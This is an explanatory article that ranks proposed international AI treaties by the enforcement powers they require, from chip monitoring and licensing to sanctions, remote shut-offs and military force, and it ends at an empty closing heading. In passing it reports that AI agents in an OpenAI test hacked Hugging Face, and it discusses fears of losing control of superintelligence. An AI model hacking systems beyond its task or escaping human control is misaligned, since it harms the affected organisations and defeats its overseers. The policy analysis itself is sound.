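# International AI treaty proposals ranked by the enforcement powers they require

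## What a treaty limiting AI has to enforce

International AI treaty proposals are plans for agreements between states to limit how far or how fast anyone develops advanced artificial intelligence. No such treaty is in force, but researchers and campaigners have published many proposals since about 2023. Some would pause development when a specified danger appears. Others would license large projects, halt them or move them into a jointly owned laboratory, and a few would put AI under a world authority. The proposals differ most in what they would let a treaty body or member states do to a state that breaks the limit, from inspecting its data centres to bombing them.

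How much enforcement power a treaty needs depends largely on how visible the forbidden activity is and how much a state could gain by continuing it in secret.

### Training runs and the chips behind them

A modern AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input. The parameters start out random. Developers feed in a stretch of text, have the model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), measure the error, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce it. A training run repeats this step over trillions of tokens. Developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, then train them further on programming or mathematics tasks, using an automatic grader to reward successful attempts. Running the finished model to answer a question or do a task is called inference.

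All of this is arithmetic, so one can count it. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the size of a run is its total FLOP. For ordinary language models a rule of thumb comes close enough. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter and working out the corrections takes about four more, which gives

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with one trillion parameters, all in use for every token, on 17 trillion tokens of text takes about 10²⁶ FLOP. Analysts often express the hardware needed in terms of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022. It performs at most about 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, and an "H100-equivalent" is that much capacity on any chip. Real training runs get perhaps 40% of the maximum, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At that rate, 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.9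 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips running for 100 days. The chips alone would draw about 20 megawatts, roughly what a small town uses.

A project of that size is hard to hide. The compute count is also available before a run starts, so an official can compare it with a number in a treaty without guessing what the finished model will be able to do. But compute is only a proxy for capability, and the amount needed for a given capability keeps falling.

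Training also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, but these are hard to control. Data and code are easy to copy, and people carry what they know across borders. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects that cost tens of thousands of dollars apiece, and few buyers other than AI developers want them by the thousand. Their supply chain is also very narrow. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes nearly all of the best ones. Three companies supply most of the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A government with influence over any of these firms can count chips as they are made or block their supply. The United States already restricts supply. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of China specialists, describes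 continuing American controls on high-end AI chips and advanced lithography equipment, alongside looser rules for some lesser chips such as Nvidia's H200.

This control is incomplete. Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s while they build up a domestic chip industry, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thought that industry was "probably many years behind", but he was also defending his government's export policy at the time. Companies can also use distant chips without owning them, by renting computing power over the internet. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to cover overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. Because the same chips are used for training and inference, counting a country's chips gives an upper bound on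 what it could train but doesn't show much about what it is training. A treaty therefore needs a way to check how chips are used as well as who owns them.

### Why states might want a limit, and why each might break it

The case for a joint limit starts with harm that crosses borders. Before the May summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, argued that a model can do catastrophic damage anywhere, whether its developer is in San Francisco or Shenzhen. It pointed to frontier models that had found software security flaws experts had missed for decades, and expected Chinese models to match them soon. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, recounted that AI agents in an OpenAI test run had hacked the AI company Hugging Face over the summer, and that a UN-backed scientific panel had warned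 that safeguards were "unravelling". Many treaty advocates have a larger fear, that developers will build superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks) and be unable to control it, in which case it would matter little which country had built it.

A state that stops alone gives up the military and economic gains but still faces these dangers from whatever its rival builds. The table below shows the payoffs for two states, A and B, that each choose whether to keep a limit or to race. A's payoff comes first in each cell, and a higher number is better.

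| | B keeps the limit | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If country B keeps the limit, country A gets a payoff of 3 by keeping it too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by keeping the limit and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both kept the limit. This is the prisoner's dilemma.

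Enforcement lowers the 4 that A gets by racing while B complies. If the payoffs are treated as real quantities, and others catch a cheat with probability *p* and then impose a loss *L*, racing while B complies is worth an average of 4 − *pL*. A therefore keeps the limit only if *pL* is greater than 1. If inspectors catch one cheat in four, the loss has to exceed 4, the full payoff from cheating. If they catch nine in ten, a loss of a little over 1.1 is enough. Better detection thus allows milder penalties, but it has to come in time, because a penalty may not deter a state that already has the capability the treaty was meant to prevent. Enforcement also doesn't change the payoffs in the right-hand column. Once B is racing openly, A still does better by racing, so even a well-enforced limit holds only while each side expects the other to observe it.

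These payoffs assume that winning the race is worthwhile. Someone who expects the winner to lose control of its own superintelligence would swap the two top numbers, giving 4 for mutual restraint and 3 for racing alone. Each state would then comply without the threat of penalties if it were confident enough that the other would too. If A believes with probability *q* that B will comply, complying is worth 1 + 3*q* to A and racing is worth 2 + *q*, so A complies whenever *q* is above one half. Monitoring might then provide most of the enforcement a treaty needs, whereas under the original payoffs it has to be backed by penalties. Some of the disagreement over how much enforcement a treaty needs is about which payoffs governments believe they face.

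On the public evidence, Washington's are closer to the first. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump agreed in September 2026 to an alert system for AI incidents but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent has called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Beijing's view is harder to read. ThePrint quoted Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment as saying that Chinese officials doubt whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough, and that both governments want to be able to manage a crisis that crosses borders. This shared interest in managing a crisis gives them a reason to talk and perhaps to share information, but not nearly enough reason to stop development.

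### The rule, the body and the means of making it stick

Any agreement to limit AI has a rule, a body that applies the rule, and a means of enforcing it. Looking at these separately helps because a design can be strong in one and have almost no substance in another.

A treaty limiting AI needs a rule that can be checked, a body to judge compliance, and a means of responding to breaches. An inspector can check, at least in principle, whether anyone has carried out a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP without a permit, whereas the parties would argue over what a ban on "dangerous AI" covers. The body receives declarations and settles doubtful cases, such as whether two runs of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP were really one run split in half. It might be an agency with its own inspectors, a committee of the parties or, in a minimal agreement, just each party's intelligence service watching the other. The response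 to a breach could range from a public rebuke to the loss of chip supplies to an attack.

A strict rule does not always come with strong enforcement powers. A total ban with no inspectors takes far less power away from states than a licensing scheme with resident inspectors at every large data centre, even though the ban sounds harsher. Treaties bind only the governments that sign them, and in most countries companies build the models, so each party has to write the rule into domestic law and apply it to firms it may regard as national champions.

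### What exists in December 2026

The ratified "Geneva" and "UN" AI treaties described on some web pages do not exist. The closest thing to a binding worldwide agreement is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union. Its 46 member states negotiated the convention with the EU and 11 non-member countries, including the United States and Japan.

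The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, and then a wait of at least three months, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026. On 23 October, the Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, still showed that as the only ratification among 21 signatories, so the convention cannot take effect before February 2027. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and China has not signed it.

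The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI would not limit AI development even if ratified. It requires the use and development of AI to be consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but sets no ceiling on training. It excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems not yet available for use, which would include a training run. Parties also choose how to deal with private companies. In the declarations reproduced in the Dutch treaty database, Norway undertakes to apply the convention's principles to private actors, the EU says it will do so through its own AI Act, and Ukraine promises only "other appropriate measures". States report on their actions to a conference of the parties, but there are no international inspectors or penalties, and parties settle disputes by negotiation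 or other peaceful means of their choosing. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), Wade Hoxtell's study of the negotiations, concludes that the exemptions for companies and national security will probably weaken the convention, though other compromises made it easier for states outside Europe to join.

Calls at the United Nations to control AI have not produced any commitment to limit it. During the General Assembly's opening week in September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing". According to Aguirre, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Security Council that they wanted common standards for testing models. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week. This was already settled US policy. At a summit in India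 in February, the US delegation had spoken of rejecting global governance in favour of national "AI sovereignty", as the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) records.

The United States has been more willing to deal with China directly. Talks in Geneva in May 2024 led to a statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September 2026, during Xi's state visit, the two governments agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) covers this agreement in three short sentences. The White House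 version uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that neither government made clear which incidents would call for use of the channel or what each would have to tell the other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which are very different rules, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding covers the use of AI in war and does not limit what anyone may build. Xi called for cooperation on safety, while Trump again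 rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi also left their dispute over chips and export controls unresolved. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practice that excludes export controls and anything resembling an arms-control bargain. That may well be the quickest route to useful talks, but it also means that the American power to withhold chips, the one instrument with real force between the two countries, does not enforce any agreed rule. Washington uses that power to stay ahead, and China has no promise that accepting a limit on AI would restore its access to chips.

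## How to rank a proposal by the powers it needs

American chip controls lack an agreed rule, whereas treaty proposals tend to lack detail on enforcement. The proposals usually describe the rule and the inspections at length, but explain much less about what members would do to a state that ignored the rule. To judge a proposal, a reader has to work out which powers it would need to achieve its aim, including any it leaves out.

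### Five powers and four questions

The scale used here has five steps. Monitoring is the power to find out, including by inspection, who holds AI chips and what they use them for. Licensing is the power to permit or forbid a training run before it starts. Sanctions are economic or diplomatic penalties, including a refusal to supply chips, equipment or computing services. Seizure means taking, disabling or destroying chips without a military attack, including by switching them off remotely. Force means sabotage, cyberattack or military action against AI facilities.

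Proposals are ranked by how far the powers they need let other states act against a government's will. A government can turn inspectors away or train without a permit, so inspection and licensing work only while it cooperates. Sanctions don't need its consent, but they can only withhold what other states supply. Seizure and force can take or destroy the chips themselves, and force also risks a war. Governments may dislike these powers in a different order. Some would probably rather face a trade penalty than have foreign inspectors living beside a military data centre.

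For each power, the reader asks who holds it, over whom, what triggers it, and whether the authors stated it or only implied it.

The body named in a treaty often does not hold the power to enforce it. Many people have called for an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the IAEA inspects nuclear sites and reports what it finds, but only the UN Security Council can respond with sanctions or military action. An "IAEA for AI" could therefore mean an agency that only inspects and reports, or one whose findings the Security Council can enforce. Even in the stronger version, the United States and China could each veto any action against themselves.

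Whether a power applies to members or outsiders matters because only members have consented to the treaty. An inspector has no right to enter a data centre in a state that never joined, so members have to rely on satellites, spies and trade restrictions.

Enforcement triggers range from a political vote to an automatic cut-off. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) suggests several responses to a breach, including trade restrictions, revoking the licences that chips need to run, and chips that deactivate themselves at a compute cap. The accused state can lobby whoever decides on a trade restriction, but it has no such opportunity when a chip deactivates itself at a cap.

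It can be hard to tell whether a proposal states a power or implies it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty under which national AI safety institutes judge whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. If it does, member states must ensure its development pauses. A government can do that only if it has the legal power to stop a company's training run, so the treaty implicitly requires every member state to have that power. The proposed provisions don't cover what other members may do if a government declines to use it.

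### Finding the powers a draft leaves out

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. In a 1961 article, which Roberts (2001) revisits in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé added that a violator will try to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction. The loss *L* in the earlier payoff calculation is therefore only what remains of the penalty after the violator has tried to escape it.

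To test a proposal for implied powers, an analyst can imagine the most determined violator it is meant to stop ignoring, evading or enduring each enforcement step in turn, and note what the other states could still do. If only a power the proposal doesn't mention would end the violator's project, then either the proposal implies that power or it cannot achieve its aim.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that covers every country, so its enforcement has to be judged against a government that openly carries on. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting secret breaches do not prevent open ones. Their next measure is to deny chips and chipmaking equipment, mainly to states outside the agreement, but a government that already has enough chips can ignore that.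 Diplomacy and economic sanctions follow, and the government may decide to live with them. After that, Scher and colleagues write, countries could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. Against a government that guards its own data centres, this means sabotage or attack, so the assessment should include force whether or not the draft articles use the word.

For some proposals, the test ends short of force even when the violating state is stubborn. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes schemes in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. If the violator cannot bypass the keys, its chips stop and the test ends at seizure. Finke's own analysis assumes that no such keys exist and that great powers comply mainly to protect their reputations. An agreement like that has an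 admitted enforcement gap, which the reader should record instead of assuming a threat that the proposal does not include.

The test also doesn't predict whether anyone would use a power. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, is unusually direct about the need for credible deterrence, including military disruption in extreme cases. It expects leaders who are worried enough to restrain their own AI to be worried enough to enforce the rule on others. Iklé was less hopeful. According to Roberts, he thought the injured state might prefer to protect long-term policies that seemed more promising than punishing a past breach.

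### Why one number is not enough

Designs can skip steps on the scale, so one that includes sanctions does not necessarily include licensing and monitoring. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence between great powers in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, using methods that range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. This requires force and enough espionage to know when to use it, but no licensing of training runs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) covers a similar regime, in which mutual threats hold back AI development without any international cooperation. The key-holding schemes skip sanctions, because a state that can switch off its rival's chips may not need them.

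Each design therefore gets both a highest power, which allows a ranking, and a power profile, which lists which of the five powers it needs over members and over outsiders, and whether each is stated or implied. Force is the highest power in both the halt proposed by Scher and colleagues and the deterrence described by Hendrycks and colleagues, so the two rank equally, but their profiles have little in common. The halt includes inspectors, a chip inventory and approval for medium-sized training runs, with force as a last resort. Deterrence by mutual sabotage relies almost entirely on the threat of force between the great powers, from the first day.

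### A worked example

Suppose twelve states, including the United States and China, sign a hypothetical Large Runs Treaty. Nobody in a member state may train an AI model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP without a permit from a new agency. The agency's inspectors visit every registered data centre. Members may not sell AI chips to non-signatories. The agency reports any breach to a conference of the parties, which may take "appropriate measures". The aim stated in the preamble is to ensure that no state builds superintelligence.

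The test case is then a government that breaks the treaty, and a member is harder to stop than a non-member because it has been free to buy chips. Suppose a member owns 60,000 H100-equivalents and decides on a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the limit. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, the run takes about eight months. The government doesn't apply for a permit and sends the inspectors home, which alerts everyone but doesn't stop the run. The conference votes for trade sanctions and an end to chip sales, but the government already has all the chips it needs and thinks superintelligence is worth eight months of lost trade. The treaty has no provision for switching chips off, so the other members can only attack the data centre or let the run finish.

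| Power | Over members | Over outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Stated: agency inspectors, on routine visits | Implied: members' intelligence services |
| Licensing | Stated: agency permits for runs above 10²⁶ FLOP | None |
| Sanctions | Implied: conference vote after a reported breach | Stated: members refuse chips from the start |
| Seizure | None | None |
| Force | Implied: any member able to attack, once sanctions fail | Implied: the same |

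The highest power the treaty states is sanctions, but it would need force to achieve its aim. To avoid relying on force, its drafters would have to add a milder way of stopping the run, such as a remote shut-off that the host government cannot disable, or settle for a smaller aim. If the aim in the preamble were only to stop companies from evading the permit rule, the hardest case would be a company that defied its own government. That government could cut off the electricity and impound the chips, so the same articles would rank at seizure.

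### What existing classifications leave open

Most reviews of AI treaty proposals sort them by the kind of institution they would create. The broadest, *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), arranges 49 proposals under seven models, from scientific panels to bodies that share out AI's benefits. This is useful for deciding what sort of organisation to set up, but it groups together designs with very different powers. The "enforcement of standards or restrictions" model includes an agency that would audit AI systems, another whose decisions the Security Council could back with military force, and a third that its own proposers compare to a world government. The joint research model is just as mixed. It includes an open supercomputing centre for scientists, which needs no power over anyone outside it, and a laboratory with a monopoly on hazardous AI, which has to stop everyone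 else from developing it.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorts by function instead. One of its two groups of functions, "International Rulemaking and Enforcement", covers setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. It includes no function for punishing a state that refuses to comply. The paper also treats licensing as part of monitoring, although a licensing agency has the power to refuse a permit, which an inspector lacks.

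Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, come closer because they sort individual policies. They start from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control, and they divide the task into three sub-problems. These are preventing escape (the use of monitored chips for a forbidden purpose), preventing uncontrolled acquisition (new chips going to unmonitored sites), and detecting hidden capacity (existing chips outside the system). They expect the last to become the hardest as dangerous training needs less compute. They then mark which policies each of eight proposals includes.

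Inspectors and chip registries are the most common policies in the table below across all eight proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that four of the eight are studies of verification, not complete agreements, so the overall count may overstate how much the field favors monitoring. The results differ when the two groups in their data are separated.

| Policy | All eight | Four full agreements | Four verification studies |
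|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Chip location registry | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Official approval before training | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Kill-switches (remote shut-off) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Export controls on AI chips | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Among the four full agreements, prior approval and kill-switches are as common as inspectors. Monitoring leads the overall count only because the count includes studies about monitoring. Four agreements are too few to generalise much from, and Koopmanschap and Barten chose proposals that describe verification or enforcement measures in detail, so the sample leaves out vaguer designs.

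The marks also record mechanisms, which do not correspond exactly to powers. Al Ramiah and colleagues have a mark for offline licensing, in which a chip needs a valid licence to keep working, but none for kill-switches, though they suggest chips that deactivate themselves. A power profile would count both mechanisms as seizure, since both result in someone's chips being disabled.

A larger omission is that Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately do not analyze what happens after detection. Their tables have no row for financial sanctions or for force. For the agreement by Scher and colleagues, one of the eight, the tables mark its export controls but omit its economic sanctions and its provision for disrupting a project. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat complete shutdown of a monitored site as a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to all its chips from a single point.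 That works if the operator obeys the treaty body, but if the operator answers to the government that is breaking the treaty, someone else has to gain access to the switch. The paper does not address who runs the controls.

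## Treaties that halt training when a condition is met

A conditional treaty lets developers keep training more capable models until someone finds that a specified danger has appeared, and then requires them to stop. A government gives up little by signing one, because most of the sacrifice comes only if the danger is found, which may never happen. Complying is harder, because the government must halt a project just after learning how powerful it is.

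### The conditional AI safety treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* traces the conditional AI safety treaty to an article the group published in *Time* in 2024. Scholefield and colleagues wrote the full version the next year. Their version leaves the main judgements to AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test frontier models.

The institutes would choose a compute threshold, decide how to count compute towards it, and revise it over time. Scholefield and colleagues give no figure, and the thresholds in the international proposals they reviewed ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of ten thousand. A state could therefore sign without knowing how many of its companies' projects the treaty would cover.

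Developers above the threshold would face audits of their models, security and risk management. Public-sector testers with access to a model's inner workings would examine it during training, at intervals the institutes approve. Accredited private firms could do the security and management audits. An institute might also demand a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a stated limit. Scholefield and colleagues cite the American nuclear regulator's goal of less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damage to a reactor core. There is no accepted method for estimating such a probability for AI. The rules would apply to both military and civilian models, with no exemption for an international laboratory.

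The pause rule has a gap. An institute "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But states have to pause development only if an institute determines that the model does pose one. If testers are worried about a model but cannot show that it is dangerous, it fails the first standard, yet states do not have to pause its development. Many hard cases would probably fall into this gap, since the British institute says that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

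Scholefield and colleagues also leave unclear who would pause development. Their summary gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development", but their list of provisions makes states responsible for enforcement, including any pause. If states hold that power, a government decides whether to act when an institute declares a danger.

### From a test result to a halt

Suppose an institute tests a large training run every 30 days. The tests take 14 days, the institute needs another 14 to reach a finding, and a review of a disputed finding takes 30. The run uses the 29,000 H100s from the earlier example, which perform about 10²⁴ FLOP a day. If the model becomes dangerous just after a test, the amount of further training depends on what the rules allow while the next test, the finding and any review are pending.

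| Rule | Further training | Compute used |
|---|---|---|
| Training stops at each test until the institute clears the model | Up to 30 days | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Training stops when the institute finds a danger | Up to 58 days | 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Training stops when a review upholds the finding | Up to 88 days | 8.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Scholefield and colleagues set no timetable, and these delays are invented, but the choice between the rules is real. Stopping at each test is the safest rule, but it takes the chips off training for 28 of every 58 days, which developers would resist. They would prefer a deadline for the testers, but that could make the rule ineffective. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes this problem in an American framework for compulsory testing before release. Government evaluators cannot block a model, and its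 developer may release it if the evaluators run out of time, so the requirement works only if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up.

Scholefield and colleagues expect that an institute may get the deepest access only to models developed in its own country, so the institutes would have to accept one another's measurements. The United States, for example, would have to rely on Chinese measurements of Chinese models, and vice versa. When they wrote, China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five bodies that together did similar work.

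Joint testing would help only if the testers were given the right model. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a halt, considers the possibility that a developer secretly substitutes a weaker one. It expects minimal versions of a safeguard against this soon, but doubts that existing chips could withstand tampering by a well-resourced state. It also finds that AI capabilities in 2026 are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, so even having the right model might not be enough.

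A government can have grounds to dispute a test result, and the conditional treaty has no procedure for settling the dispute. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer hard questions about biology without being able to help a novice build a weapon. Righetti suggests working backwards from evidence that would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial with non-experts. Such a trial might settle a dispute about bioweapons, but it is harder to imagine one for loss of control, because the most convincing positive result would be an actual loss of control.

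Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Agreeing on the signs in advance would leave less room for dispute. Making the brakes enforceable is harder, because under the conditional treaty each government controls its own.

### Plan A: a slower race, then a pause

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a decade of restraint on AI development. In this scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. AI then improves more slowly until it matches top human experts in 2035, when development pauses until 2040. The group recommends this plan but does not expect it to happen.

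States declare their AI compute, count chips and let auditors into computing clusters, and companies must publish their AI research. Publication allows dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the leaders. It also helps other governments judge how close a developer is to the pause level without relying on that developer's national institute.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026), who also co-wrote Plan A, describe an audit to show whether companies are slowing down. A company logs each job its chips do, auditors check the log, and the public sees the totals. In their illustration, research to make AI more capable takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. They concede that the basic audit is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to disguise their work. They think additional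 measures could hold the error to about 6%. If that is 6% of a company's whole fleet, a firm with a million H100-equivalents could hide 60,000 of them, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about seven weeks.

A state might cheat with a secret project instead. According to a passage that a reader quotes on the AI Futures Project's blog, such a project would have less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and moving fast enough to win, so it would not be worth trying. But whether it is worth trying also depends on how much the state would gain by winning and lose by being exposed. If winning is worth *G* and exposure means a loss of *L*, a state with a 10% chance of success and a 90% chance of exposure gains on average by cheating if *L* is less than one-ninth of *G*. Because the prize is superintelligence, even a penalty of one-ninth its value would be very large.

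The penalty in Plan A is "mutually assured compute destruction". The phrase recalls nuclear deterrence and suggests that each side keeps its chips where the other could destroy them. Each side could do this through a shut-off built into the other's chips, but if the shut-off failed or the cheating state had removed it, the other side would need force to carry out the penalty.

The reader who quoted the 10% figure objected that China would gain by signing and cheating, because the deal would slow America down anyway. But China would get that benefit from signing, even if it didn't cheat. The objection is stronger if China would lose little by being caught. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post interprets Plan A as a plan in which the deal is expected to collapse eventually and the race to resume. If so, a state would have less of the deal left to lose as the collapse approached,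 and deterrence would depend more on the threat to its chips.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that the deal could start on schedule. Plan A needs declarations and new monitoring equipment for about 99% of the world's AI compute, and it allows roughly three years to get from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement. According to Friedman, the project acknowledges in its own assessment that core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring either has not started or is not on track. Governments would still have to trust the inspectors, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. Friedman also considers it a serious omission that Plan A treats Taiwan as a side issue, since so many of the chips come from there.

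The review *Plan A by AI 2040* is more hopeful about the later years, when it expects AI to become useful for enforcement, including through reliable lie detection. But it accepts that these tools will be weak when the deal needs them to get started. Better detection also might not be enough, because, as a contributor to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* points out, the people in charge can still explain away evidence of danger.

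Another commenter on the launch post wanted a stricter plan that also restricts sharing research, arguing that limits on data centres will fail if researchers publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Others replied that Plan A does try to slow progress in algorithms. They also warned that if only the US and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out. Open research makes cheating easier to notice but also gives every potential cheat the latest methods, and neither side offered a solution to this problem.

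*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares some authors with Plan A, is more flexible about the order of events. It suggests that it may be good to start with American regulation and then extend it abroad. It argues that this would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less capable.

### Powers held in reserve

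A conditional halt arguably needs the same enforcement powers as an immediate one, held in reserve until the condition is met. The government that would have violated an immediate halt could still violate a conditional one, and by then it would have more chips and a better model. If only an attack would have stopped that government earlier, a finding by a safety institute will not stop it once the condition is met.

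The argument is mostly right for sanctions, seizure and force. Some of these powers even weaken before the condition is met. A chip embargo becomes less effective as a state stockpiles chips or learns to make its own, and a remote shut-off works only if someone installed it beforehand. The parties would have to agree on such measures, and pay for them, long before anyone had shown they were necessary.

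A conditional treaty needs monitoring of chip use from its first day, and in this respect it requires more power at the start than a total shutdown does. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost every slowdown short of switching off the chips depends on knowing what companies use them for. Even a rule that never mentions compute, such as a delay before a company uses a new model internally, fails if the company can break it on unmonitored chips. A complete shutdown is cruder but easier to check. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a non-expert's survey, concludes that a pause today would probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, with better tools later allowing the centres to reopen.

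The trigger might also change what governments want. A frightening and credible test result could persuade them that winning the race is not worth the risk, and milder penalties would then be enough. It could just as easily make a government more determined to continue, because a model that is brilliant at cyberattacks is both a danger to everyone and evidence of what its owner could gain from further training.

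The competitors' ranking on the day of the halt also matters. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. A halt triggered by the leading model would freeze the ranking, giving the state in second place a reason to dispute whether the condition had been met. Plan A reduces this problem by letting others catch up before the pause, but more companies are then near the limit when the pause begins.

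### Waiting for evidence

If a conditional treaty does so little to reduce the enforcement powers required, the case for it has to rest on politics and evidence. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of California's AI law, notes that rules made too early may entrench policies that don't work, while delay may leave society exposed to serious harm. Scholefield and colleagues accept that the public may respond only to concrete harm, which is why they want companies to report incidents now. Even *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which sets out a much stricter agreement, acknowledges that worried states might prefer smaller steps before shutting down research. Waiting also gives engineers time to build the monitoring tools.

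The reply is that limits must come before dangerous systems exist, because tests can find dangers in a model only after it has been trained. If training is then paused, the model's parameters still exist, and a thief could copy them or a frightened government could decide to use them. The trigger must therefore be set below the dangerous level, and with current tests nobody knows how far below. MIRI thinks evaluators might catch up if an agreement slowed progress at the frontier, which is a reason to start limiting training before tests are good enough to serve as a trigger.

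Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that reverses the condition, stopping dangerous development first and letting it resume once it can proceed without catastrophic risk. Both arrangements require someone to judge whether AI is safe. If nobody can tell, training continues under the conditional treaty, because the duty to pause never takes effect, but stays stopped under the halt. That is a strong argument for the halt to someone who expects the evidence to remain unclear until very late. Someone who doubts the danger will see it as a drawback, since the halt might never end.

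### Audits without a penalty, and how the designs rank

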